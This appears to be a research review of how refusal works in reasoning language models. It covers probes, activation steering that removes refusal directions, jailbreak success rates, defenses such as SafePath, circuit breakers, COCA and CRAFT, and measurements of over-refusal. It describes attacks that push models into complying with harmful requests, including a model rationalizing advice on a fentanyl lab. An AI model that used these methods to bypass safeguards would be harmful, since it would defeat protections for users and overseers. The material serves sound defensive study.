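The two experiments' measurements are consistent with each other, and both groups found that answers vary little once the reasoning is fixed. Ri and colleagues interpret this to mean that the rest of the process just completes an early decision, while Yamaguchi and colleagues interpret it to mean that the reasoning determines the answer. These interpretations can both be true if the decision forms in the opening sentences of the reasoning, after the first token but well before the reasoning ends.

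### What defenses that act on the reasoning do

Defenses that insert text into the reasoning provide another causal test. Ri and colleagues ran nine existing defenses on their four models. These included SafePath, which begins the reasoning with a five-word sentence about thinking of safety first, and SafeRemind, which inserts a reminder when the model appears to be settling on an answer. They also retrained the models with STAR-1, the adaptation of deliberative alignment mentioned earlier. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate.

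| Model | No defense | SafePath | SafeRemind | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 6.0% | 68.2%, 13.5% | 80.8%, 11.0% | 41.0%, 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 21.2% | 30.7%, 49.1% | 32.5%, 44.9% | 39.2%, 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 38.5% | 31.9%, 71.9% | 33.3%, 70.4% | 35.8%, 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5%, 44.9% | 22.5%, 48.8% | 21.3%, 49.2% | 71.7%, 14.8% |

SafePath's results suggest that the outcome is often undecided when the reasoning begins. SafePath leaves the prompt and its activations unchanged, yet it cut attack success on Olmo-3-7B-Think by 40 percentage points. On gpt-oss-20b, both rates changed by only about four points, which fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that this model's outcome depends less on how its reasoning begins.

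None of the 36 combinations of model and defense lowered both error rates. On Phi-4-Reasoning, SafePath prevented harmful answers to about 15% of the harmful prompts but made the model refuse another 33% of the harmless ones. The inserted sentences mostly seem to make the model more likely to refuse, without helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They also made the reasoning less varied, reducing the number of swings, or of swings with a real effect, in 22 of 24 comparisons.

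Training on STAR-1, a set of a thousand examples written by another model, made gpt-oss-20b comply with harmful prompts far more often. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about its policies, and the new examples may have displaced some of that training. A second round of reasoning-based safety training can therefore make a model less safe, so its effects need to be tested.

Training a model on safety reasoning can also make a probe less accurate. Methods that use reasoning from another source, such as STAR-1, lowered the first-token probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average, while methods that use the model's own reasoning left it about the same. A developer who trains a model this way after building a probe for it can't assume that the probe will still detect the signal it relied on.

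### When an early signal causes the answer

A probe can predict an answer from activations that don't cause it, just as a barometer can predict rain without causing it. To test for causation, researchers have to change those activations and see whether the answer changes.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this for yes-or-no questions instead of refusals. In their main experiments, they told five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to reason step by step about questions such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible or whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They computed the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers at the last token before the reasoning, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal.

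This direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social behavior. On logical deduction, where reasoning usually improved accuracy, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. The models had apparently settled the easy questions before reasoning and were still working on many of the harder ones. *Reasoning theater*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, also found final answers in the activations early in the reasoning. In one of its examples, a model favored the wrong answer to a programming question until step 38, when the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

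Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the direction while they reasoned. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally strong steering in a random direction. The models sometimes invented facts to support the new answer. One model justified its answer by calling the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player. In other cases, a model stated correct premises and then drew the opposite conclusion. The experiment doesn't fully isolate an early decision, because the steering stayed on until the model had given its answer and could have biased the answer directly.

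Mistaken reasoning could also overturn these models' early answers. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models seldom needed the reasoning. But when Cox and colleagues substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms, the questions on which they had seemed most committed.

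In gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model in the study, the early direction predicted answers less well than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Even there, steering along the direction changed hardly any answers. This is the clearest example of a signal that predicts an outcome without controlling it. The steering method might have been unsuited to the model, but Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, also conclude from steering experiments that refusal in a reasoning model depends on both its activations and its written reasoning.

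Some evidence suggests that activations affect refusal before the model writes anything. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examined 13 requests that a model refused when they were put plainly but answered when a longer exchange led up to them. It computed the difference between the activations in the two versions at one layer. Adding that difference only while the model read the longer version restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. Activations on the prompt can therefore be enough to cause a refusal, but the researchers chose these cases because the model refused one version and answered the other, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens.

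### Recognizing harm before deciding to refuse

Some of the early signal may show that the model has recognized harm but not yet decided what to do about it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tested a medical language model with unsafe clinical requests. While the model was still reading, signs of concern about safety appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse, and for none of 20 harmless ones. They also appeared for the six harmful requests it answered. Signs of an intention to refuse were mostly absent until the model began its answer, and never appeared for those six.

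The sample is small, but the result agrees with the findings of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025). It also affects which probe to choose. If a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests, a probe that perfectly predicts the model's refusals flags only the 80 it already refuses, so the probe adds no protection. A probe trained to recognize harm might still flag some of the 20.

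The high AUROCs in Ri and colleagues' study come from the first kind of probe, so they are not evidence that a harm probe would duplicate the reasoning. They do suggest that the two would overlap on the many requests where recognition and refusal coincide.

### How the signal changes as the reasoning grows

Ri and colleagues tracked how well the activations separate eventual refusals from eventual compliances at each point $t$ in the reasoning. Their measure divides the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$, by $V$, the total spread within the groups:

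$$J(t)=\frac{\lVert \mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{V(t)}.$$

In all four models, and in five others including the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, this measure was high at the first token, fell through the middle and rose again at the end. Chains of reasoning on different subjects have very different activations in the middle, which increases the spread even if the two averages stay equally far apart, so the dip doesn't necessarily mean that the decision no longer held. A probe that works well at the first token may lose accuracy later, so developers would need to test it at each position where they plan to use it.

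*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a probe's estimate of whether the model would refuse. In many poorly aligned reasoning models given harmful prompts, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers traced most of the drop to a set of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that suppressed refusal. Long reasoning about unrelated matters can also weaken the internal refusal signal.

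If a late drop of this kind leads the model to comply, a probe that reads only the first token would wrongly predict a refusal. The written reasoning might also look safe, because the drop happens at its very end. A probe that keeps reading until the answer begins could detect the drop. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) supports reading activations during the reasoning, since a simple probe in that study predicted the safety of final answers better than monitors that read the text.

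## What happens when steering is applied to a model that reasons?

A reasoning model's answer depends partly on the reasoning it has already written, so steering can change the answer both directly and by changing that reasoning. Reasoning written before steering starts can instead hold the model to its original decision. Most experiments steer models away from refusal, as an attacker would, so they are better evidence about attacks than about steering as a safeguard.

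### Keeping, removing or rewriting the reasoning

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang and colleagues separated the effect of steering from the effect of the reasoning text. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it had refused. They computed a refusal direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions, then subtracted it at one layer for every token. The model always picked its most probable next token, which removed randomness from its output.

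| Steering during the answer | Reasoning before the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0% |
| On, with a direction from the end of the request | Original | 39% |
| On, with a direction from the end of the reasoning | Original | 43% |
| On | None | 70% |
| On | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| Off | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, steering made the model answer 39 of the 100 requests. Steering also changed the activations the model computed as it read that reasoning, so only the words stayed the same. Steering with the other direction made the model answer 43, a difference that could easily be chance. The remaining experiments used the direction from the end of the request.

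Removing the original reasoning while keeping steering on raised compliance from 39% to 70%. The reasoning text had therefore prevented the model from answering about 31 requests that steering would otherwise have made it answer.

Yang and colleagues did not report how often the model complies without steering or reasoning. If it complied often in that condition, the 70% would be weak evidence about the effect of steering. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on the same model in *SafeChain*. When they forced it to leave its reasoning empty, 99.7% of its responses to 310 harmful requests were safe. The unreported compliance rate is therefore probably close to 0%, and steering probably accounts for nearly all of the 70%.

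Under the same steering, compliance rose from 39% to 94% when the model wrote new reasoning, so the 55-point increase came from the change in the text. One request asked for a false article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin. The original reasoning discussed the harm of defamation and ended with a decision to decline. The steered reasoning went straight to the choice of a president and a headline. Yang and colleagues noticed that ethical considerations disappeared in several examples but did not check how general this was.

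Finally, they switched steering off and gave the model the reasoning it had written under steering. It answered 48% of the requests, compared with 0% after its original reasoning. The steered reasoning alone could therefore produce much of steering's effect, though compliance was still 46 points lower than with steering on.

### Do the two effects add up?

A simple calculation, which Yang and colleagues did not make, compares the 94% with what the separate effects would predict. Steering alone unlocked 39% of requests and rewritten reasoning alone unlocked 48%. If these effects were independent, a request would stay refused only if both failed:

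$$1-(1-0.39)(1-0.48)=1-0.61\times0.52\approx0.68.$$

The prediction is 68%, well below the observed 94%. Even if the two had unlocked entirely different requests, they would account for only 39 + 48 = 87, so at least seven requests must have needed both.

A threshold could explain this without any special interaction between steering and reasoning. Suppose the model refuses whenever some internal refusal score is above zero, and a request starts with a score of 5. If steering lowers the score by 3 and compliant reasoning also lowers it by 3, either one alone leaves a score of 2 and the model still refuses, but together they bring it to −1 and the model answers.

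The calculation is only suggestive because the experiment covers one distilled model with 8 billion parameters. Results also varied by layer, and the steering figures come from the layer that worked best on the same 100 requests. The best layer can differ between conditions, so the percentages may not come from the same intervention.

The labels are also imperfect. On 50 responses labeled by hand, the classifier was correct 86% of the time and labeled 16% of refusals as compliance. One response published as an example of compliance describes general ways to disable antivirus software, then recommends studying computer defense instead. Errors like these could account for the seven requests, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 68% and 94%.

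Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust to changes in activations alone. This is true when the reasoning was written before steering began, but an attacker who controls the activations would normally steer from the start, while the model writes its reasoning. Steering succeeded 94% of the time in that condition, which Yang and colleagues say matches its usual success rate on models without reasoning. Reasoning therefore gave this model little protection against such an attacker.

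### Removing the refusal direction from four models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from the four reasoning models they had studied earlier, at every layer and token, as Arditi and colleagues had done with ordinary chat models. They computed one version of the direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from all the tokens of the reasoning. The two versions pointed in quite different directions, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models.

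The table shows the share of 487 harmful or borderline prompts that each model refused. The last two columns show average compliance, from 0 to 1, on 24 prompts that all four models had consistently refused.

| Model | Refused before removal | Refused after removal: reasoning direction | Refused after removal: prompt direction | Score on 24 prompts: reasoning direction | Score on 24 prompts: prompt direction |
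|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Removing the direction eliminated most refusals, even in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its policies. The effect was weaker on the 24 prompts that every model refused. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore describe the method as less reliable on reasoning models than on ordinary chat models. They chose the layer for each direction using some of the held-out prompts, so these results may be somewhat optimistic.

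Some of the apparent resistance in gpt-oss-20b came from broken output. With the prompt direction removed, 39.9% of its chains of reasoning on the 24 prompts never finished, often because the model got stuck in a loop or wrote gibberish. Each unfinished response counted as 0. The overall average was 0.56, so the average among the roughly 60% that finished was about 0.56/0.60 = 0.93, or nearly full compliance. With the reasoning direction removed, only 4.1% failed to finish, so most of the low scores reflect actual refusals or partial answers.

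The method of steering may matter as much as the direction. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, removing the prompt direction produced an average score of only 0.29, whereas Yang and colleagues obtained 94% compliance by subtracting a similar direction. Subtraction can push the component along a direction below zero, while removal can only bring it to zero. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but it is untested, and the prompts and scoring also differed.

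Removing the refusal direction also changed what the models wrote in their reasoning. gpt-oss-20b had originally cited its policy and refused the request about equipping a fentanyl laboratory. With the direction removed, it wrote that the user might be a scientist and the laboratory a research facility. It also wrote that "hard to trace" sounded suspicious, but gave the advice anyway. Because the reasoning still contained signs that the request was harmful, a monitor looking for such signs might catch a response that the model failed to refuse.

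The models also became worse at ordinary reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult general reasoning problems. With two exceptions, scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. Arditi and colleagues had found little loss in ordinary chat models. In reasoning models, the refusal direction seems to overlap with activations used for other work, so a safeguard that changes it could also affect harmless tasks.

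### Recovering from steering in mid-answer

A model can sometimes recover from steering while the steering is still on. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Llama-3.3-70B and four smaller models. None of the five is a reasoning model, so the recoveries appeared in their answers.

McKenzie and colleagues asked the models 38 practical questions, such as how to organize a closet, while steering them toward an unrelated topic. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable topics. The researchers adjusted the strength for each feature until the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. Without steering, answers scored about 90.

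In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered toward body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, with a stray reference to optics. A judging model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved its answer in about half of those cases, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The smaller models all recovered less than 1% of the time. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%. The instruction made the model restart more often, but each restart was about as likely to succeed as before.

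McKenzie and colleagues ran several controls to find out what caused the recoveries:

- **No steering.** None of the models restarted in any of 7,892 responses, so restarting was not simply a habit.
- **Off-topic text without steering.** They gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer to continue. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In matching steered runs, it restarted only 2% to 3% of the time and about half succeeded.
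- **On-topic text with steering.** Steered text scored 8.7 with no on-topic text before it and 30.4 after an on-topic passage. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5.
- **Other directions.** Directions computed from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate, 3.6%.
- **Switching features off.** Turning off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate to 2.8%. Turning off random features with similar activity did not lower it.

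The second control shows that a model can notice a mistake by reading its own text, without detecting the change in its activations. Steering made such corrections rarer and less successful. On-topic text explained only about half of the improvement after a correction, and McKenzie and colleagues could not determine what caused the rest.

Visible reasoning might give a model more chances to recover in this way, because it generates and processes more text before answering. Recovery would require that text to contain something the model can detect as wrong. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, steering often removed the ethical considerations from the reasoning, which left less to prompt a correction.

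Training a model to detect steering doesn't necessarily make it resistant to steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a direction to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of cases involving concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms, and the reasoning model QwQ 32B detected 94.8%. The researchers then steered five of the models, but not QwQ, toward wrong answers to factual questions. Steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training than before.

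The training had also weakened refusals. Without steering, one model complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before the training. The higher susceptibility to steering may therefore be a side effect of further training rather than of detection itself, but in either case a model that reports steering accurately can still follow it.

### Would reasoning resist protective steering?

If reasoning can counteract steering toward compliance, it might also counteract steering toward refusal. McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance could protect a model against hostile changes to its activations but interfere with helpful ones, because the model cannot distinguish between them. The concern about refusal is an inference, because McKenzie and colleagues steered models off topic and the other main experiments steered them toward compliance.

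Models may resist protective steering less than off-topic steering. McKenzie and colleagues excluded abstract features, such as politely rejecting a user's request, from their tests because models struggle to recognize steering toward them as abnormal. A refusal is a normal response and may contain nothing to prompt a correction, unlike a sudden discussion of body positions in an answer about probability.

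Some studies have steered reasoning models toward refusal. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, worked with an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that often avoided questions about sensitive Chinese politics. Steering one way removed this behavior while the model continued to refuse harmful requests, and steering the other way could produce refusals on chosen topics. *Self-Guard* found that a safety direction raised the probability of refusal in models of every size tested, once something had triggered their awareness of safety. These results don't show whether steering would have worked better without reasoning.

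To find out, researchers could run the experiment by Yang and colleagues in reverse. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) already tests steering both ways, subtracting a refusal direction on harmful requests and adding it on ordinary ones. The new experiment would start with harmful requests that a reasoning model answers, and steer it toward refusal under four conditions:

1. Keep the original reasoning, which led to compliance.
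2. Remove the reasoning.
3. Let the model write new reasoning under steering.
4. Give the model that new reasoning with steering off.

The researchers would also need to measure refusals without steering, both with the original reasoning and with none, because removing reasoning can itself make a model refuse more. Suppose the unsteered model refuses 0 of 100 requests with its original reasoning and 10 with none. If steering raises these figures to 30 and 80, it adds 30 refusals with the reasoning and 70 without it, so the reasoning has made steering less effective. If steering instead adds about 30 in both cases, there is no sign of this effect.

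Choosing the layer and strength on requests not used for testing would avoid the upward bias in the original figures. Including harmless requests would show whether steering had merely made the model refuse everything. The test should also include a model trained by deliberative alignment, since its reasoning may respond differently to steering than that of a model that only imitates another's reasoning.

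The first condition resembles a system in which a probe turns steering on late, after the model's reasoning has moved toward complying. If protective steering behaves like steering toward compliance, it would work better when applied from the first token of the reasoning, while it can still influence what the model writes. A developer could test this by starting the same steering at different points.

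### Suppressing reasoning as a defense

Yang and colleagues suggest detecting a refusal signal in the activations and then suppressing the reasoning, so that an attacker can't use it to override the refusal. Their results give this idea little support. Compliance was 70% with the reasoning removed, compared with 94% when the model rewrote it under steering and 39% when the original reasoning was kept. An attacker who can steer the model also controls the software that runs it, and could leave the reasoning on.

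Suppression is more promising against users who can only write prompts. Jiang and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning in six DeepSeek models without steering them. These are the results for the model that Yang and colleagues used:

| Reasoning | Safe responses to harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Safe responses to jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| None | 99.7% | 96.8% |
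| One short sentence | 98.1% | 70.8% |
| Much longer than normal | 61.3% | 52.0% |

The choice of requests probably explains why one study found an improvement without reasoning while the other found that reasoning strengthened refusal. Yang and colleagues selected requests that the model had refused, so the original reasoning argued for refusal. Jiang and colleagues did not select requests this way, and the reasoning led to a harmful answer on many of theirs. Reasoning can reinforce either refusal or a harmful answer, depending on its content.

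The benefit of turning reasoning off is much smaller in other models. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful prompts. Turning reasoning off lowered the share of harmful answers from 41.4% to 35.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 35.6% to 32.3% in the 14-billion one, and from 41.5% to 30.9% in the 32-billion one. Suppressing reasoning would probably backfire in gpt-oss-20b, because *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that reasoning made this model refuse more often.

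Turning reasoning off for every request would also sacrifice the model's ability to solve hard problems. Yang and colleagues suggest turning it off only when a detector flags a request, which would limit that loss. But if the detector predicts refusal, this would add protection only when the model is initially inclined to refuse and its reasoning then leads it to comply. A probe for harmfulness might flag more of the harmful requests.

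A system with such a probe could also return a fixed refusal instead of the model's answer. This would stop every flagged attack, whereas a model without reasoning might still answer some of them. But suppression does less harm when the probe flags a harmless question, because the user can still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Testing whether this advantage justifies the extra risk would require comparing suppression with a fixed refusal, using the same probe and threshold.

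## Do reasoning and activation controls protect better together than apart?

In the steering experiments, changes to activations and changes to the reasoning text reinforced each other when both pushed a model toward harmful answers. They might also reinforce each other as safeguards. To find out, researchers would need the four-condition test described earlier. If $a_A$ is the attack success rate with the activation control alone, $a_R$ the rate with safety reasoning alone and $a_{AR}$ the rate with both, the gain from combining them is

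$$G=\min(a_A,a_R)-a_{AR}.$$

This comparison is fair only if the over-refusal rates match. Suppose the pair has an attack success rate of 10% and refuses 12% of harmless requests, while steering alone has an attack success rate of 20% and refuses 6%. If stronger steering alone also refuses 12% of harmless requests and lets through 11% of attacks, the pair lowers attack success by one percentage point at the same refusal rate, rather than by half. The attacker should also optimize new prompts against each condition, since prompts that fail against the pair may fail only because nobody designed them for it.

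No published study appears to meet all these requirements, but five come close enough to be useful. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines activation-based methods with COCA, which trains a model to name the harmful concept in a request before answering. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, which rewards a model for both safe text and safe activations. *Self-Guard* adds steering to a safety prompt. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) steers reasoning models along separate directions for 20 safety principles. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares circuit breakers with a reasoning defense but does not combine them.

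| Study | Neither | Activation control alone | Safety reasoning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCA | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| CRAFT | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Self-Guard | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chain of Risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SafePath | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three studies with a combined condition matched over-refusal rates or tested an attack designed around the combined defense.

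### Naming the harmful concept before answering

Yang, Chen and colleagues started with 10,000 harmful instructions and 60,000 helpful ones. GPT-4o rewrote the responses to follow a fixed format: the model reasons about the request, lists the concepts involved, checks whether any are unsafe, and then answers or refuses. Given a question about evading the police, the model lists "evading law enforcement" and "illegal activities" and refuses.

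They trained models on this data with LoFiT and ReFT, which leave the original weights fixed and learn small changes to the activations. LoFiT adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads. ReFT edits the activation $h$ along a few directions, the rows of a matrix $R$:

$$h\leftarrow h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh).$$

Here $Rh$ is the activation's current position along those directions, and $Wh+b$ is the learned position that replaces it. For comparison, they trained the same methods on ordinary refusals. They also tested circuit breakers with and without the concept reasoning. The table shows average attack success over six kinds of jailbreak.

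| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, without concept reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, with it | Qwen 2.5 7B, without it | Qwen 2.5 7B, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT | 44.9% | 10.4% | 40.0% | 16.9% |
| ReFT | 44.3% | 22.4% | 39.5% | 20.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.8% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |

The large improvements with LoFiT and ReFT are weaker evidence for combining safeguards than they appear. These methods learn whatever responses they are trained on, so the comparison is really between learning to refuse and learning to reason. A model with ordinary fine-tuning on the same reasoning data might have done just as well, but neither the main results nor the appendices include one. The baseline was also weak. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with neither addition, averaged 14.8% on the same six attacks. (The paper prints 17.7%, which does not match its six individual figures.)

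The gain almost disappears in the comparison with circuit breakers, which is more relevant because circuit breakers are a safeguard in their own right. Most of the remaining gain comes from requests disguised as programming tasks, where the attack success rate fell from 40.0% to 34.5% on Llama and from 32.0% to 30.5% on Qwen. With 200 such prompts, that is 11 and 3 fewer successful attacks, which could be chance.

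Circuit breakers and concept reasoning also seem to share a weakness. On Llama, the disguised requests succeeded 36.0% of the time with LoFiT and concept reasoning, and 40.0% with circuit breakers alone. If those failures were independent, only about 14% of the requests would get past the combination, but 34.5% did. Chua and colleagues found that such requests suppress both the harmfulness and refusal signals in the activations. Concept reasoning apparently did little to restore those signals.

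The combination may have a benefit that the attack success rate doesn't measure. Circuit breakers produced garbled text in 28.5% to 35.9% of responses to three of the jailbreaks and in every response to requests written in cipher. A safety classifier counts garbled text as safe, so if concept reasoning turned it into readable refusals, users would benefit but the attack success rate would stay the same. Yang, Chen and colleagues did not report how often the combination produced garbled text.

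Concept reasoning reduced over-refusal when used with LoFiT. On 250 safe prompts from XSTest, Qwen's over-refusal rate fell from 32.8% to 21.2%, and the other three models' rates also fell. The models therefore did not become safer just by refusing more readily. However, there are no over-refusal figures for circuit breakers, with or without concept reasoning.

The content of the reasoning mattered too. When Yang, Chen and colleagues replaced the specific reasoning in the training data with fixed, generic text such as "violation of ethical guidelines", attack success on Llama rose by an average of about 17 percentage points, with a range of 3.5 to 36 depending on the attack and on which part they replaced. If this test used LoFiT, as the paper's other follow-up tests did, attack success would have been about 27%, well below the 44.9% for ordinary refusals. Specific reasoning would then account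 for about half the improvement, and the fixed format for the rest.

### Does reasoning make harmfulness easier to separate?

COCA proposes a geometric explanation. Pushing activations along one direction works best when a straight boundary separates harmful activations from harmless ones. Suppose each activation has two numbers, each 0 or 1, and a request is harmful when exactly one of them is 1. No straight line separates the harmful activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), from the harmless ones, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

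If the model writes down that a request is harmful, its later activations could contain a third number recording that conclusion. The harmful activations would then become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the harmless ones (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). A threshold of 0.5 on the third number would separate the two groups.

Visible reasoning could plausibly make activation controls more effective, since everything the model writes feeds back into its activations. The evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots in which harmful and harmless prompts are further apart after COCA training. A direct test would measure how accurately a linear probe separates the two kinds of prompts. The plots also appear to show activations on the instructions, before the model has named any concept, so they can't show that the written text caused the separation.

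Yang, Chen and colleagues also present a theorem to explain why activation-based methods need this help. Write $v$ for the original activation and $r(v)$ for the edited one. The damage done by an edit is the average squared distance it moves the activations:

$$J(r)=E\lVert r(v)-v\rVert^2.$$

The paper allows some directions to count more than others. According to the theorem, an edit that makes activations independent of harmfulness but still lets them vary between requests does more damage than replacing every activation with the overall average. Removing harmfulness while keeping anything useful would therefore be worse than erasing everything.

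A simple example contradicts the theorem. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the second is 1 for chemistry and −1 for history, with all four combinations equally common. Setting the first number to 0 removes all information about harmfulness but preserves the subject. This edit moves every activation by 1, so the damage is 1² = 1. Replacing every activation with the average, (0, 0), moves both numbers by 1, so the damage is 1² + 1² = 2. By the theorem, the first edit should do more damage than the second, but it does half as much.

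One step of the proof wrongly treats the edited activation as constant within the harmful group and within the harmless group. Independence only means that the edited activation has the same distribution in both groups. In the example, the second number still varies within each group. The proof would work if it also assumed that the edited activation is uncorrelated with the original within each group. But an edit that preserves the subject of a request, as in the example, violates that assumption, so the repaired theorem doesn't rule out the kind of edit a developer would want.

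Another result is meant to show that training on concepts concentrates information about harmfulness along one direction. It considers a simplified model with one classifier that labels the concept and another that chooses whether to refuse. Once training has settled, the covariance between the activations $h$ and the harmfulness label $Z$ is a multiple of the first classifier's weights $w$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,Z)=(\alpha+\gamma)\,w.$$

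For a yes-or-no label, however, this covariance is a single vector, proportional to the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations. It doesn't reflect any other difference between the two groups. In the earlier example with two numbers, both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the covariance is zero. Training could end with both classifiers' weights at zero and still satisfy the equation, even though no straight line separates the groups. The support for COCA therefore comes from its experiments.

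### Circuit breakers on a reasoning model

The models in the COCA study learned to write short, structured reasoning. Jeung and colleagues instead applied circuit breakers to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons at length. They had two distilled models write reasoning and answers for harmful questions, then used the 3,724 examples that a classifier judged harmful to train the circuit breakers.

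The SafePath paper found that the circuit breaker "struggles to provide robust protection" on this model against five kinds of jailbreak. Training the model to write the SafePath reminder cut average attack success on the same jailbreaks from 52.6% to 8.8%. Results from ordinary chat models may therefore not carry over to reasoning models. But this doesn't show that long reasoning defeats circuit breakers, since the COCA study used different models, attacks and training data.

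No one appears to have published a test of circuit breakers on a model trained by deliberative alignment. OpenAI's gpt-oss models would suit such a test because they had that training, unlike DeepSeek's distilled models, and researchers can retrain them.

### Rewarding safe text and safe activations

CRAFT comes closest to having all four conditions, although it combines the two approaches during training instead of running two safeguards side by side. It addresses a failure in which a model works through harmful details in its reasoning and then refuses in its answer.

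Luo and colleagues first trained a small network to convert the activation at the last token of the reasoning into a point $z$. The training groups these points into safe, unsafe and borderline ("rethink") clusters, with centers $\mu_{\text{safe}}$, $\mu_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $\mu_{\text{rethink}}$. Another small network estimates from $z$ the probability $p_z$ that the reasoning is safe. A separate grader reads the final answer and gives the probability $p_y$ that it is safe. Reinforcement learning then uses a weighted sum of three rewards:

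$$R_{\text{activation}}=\alpha\cos(z,\mu_{\text{safe}})-\beta\cos(z,\mu_{\text{unsafe}})+\gamma\cos(z,\mu_{\text{rethink}}),$$

$$R_{\text{text}}=2p_y-1,\qquad R_{\text{consistency}}=1-|p_z-p_y|.$$

For example, a refusal with $p_y$ = 0.95 gets a text reward of 0.9, whatever the reasoning contained. The consistency reward is only 0.3 if the activations suggest unsafe reasoning, with $p_z$ = 0.25, but it rises to 0.95 if $p_z$ = 0.9.

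The table shows the effect of removing rewards from the training of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is safer. The last column averages the published answer scores from the JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks.

| Rewards used in training | Harm in reasoning and answers | Harm in answers only |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.524 | 0.40 |
| Text only | 0.423 | 0.29 |
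| Activation and consistency | 0.279 | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.099 | 0.06 |

Combining the text reward with both activation-based rewards was clearly better than using the text reward or the activation-based rewards alone. The combination lowered the overall score by 0.425, more than the sum of the separate reductions (0.101 + 0.245 = 0.346). Both activation-based rewards were necessary for this larger reduction. With the text reward and only one of them, the score stayed between 0.353 and 0.371.

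These are the most encouraging results for combining the two approaches, but the conditions don't separate them cleanly. The consistency reward uses the grader's score for the answer, so the third row still includes information from the text. The text reward depends only on the final answer, so the second row doesn't show the effect of training the model to reason about safety rules. Luo and colleagues reported no over-refusal rates, but they found that average scores on math and coding tests rose from 0.569 to 0.602, so the training had not damaged the model's general abilities.

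Training and testing used the same kind of grader, which could have inflated the results. An unrelated classifier gave similar figures for the full method on JailbreakBench, where the harm score fell from 0.514 to 0.105. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested attacks that fully adapt to the method's use of activations.

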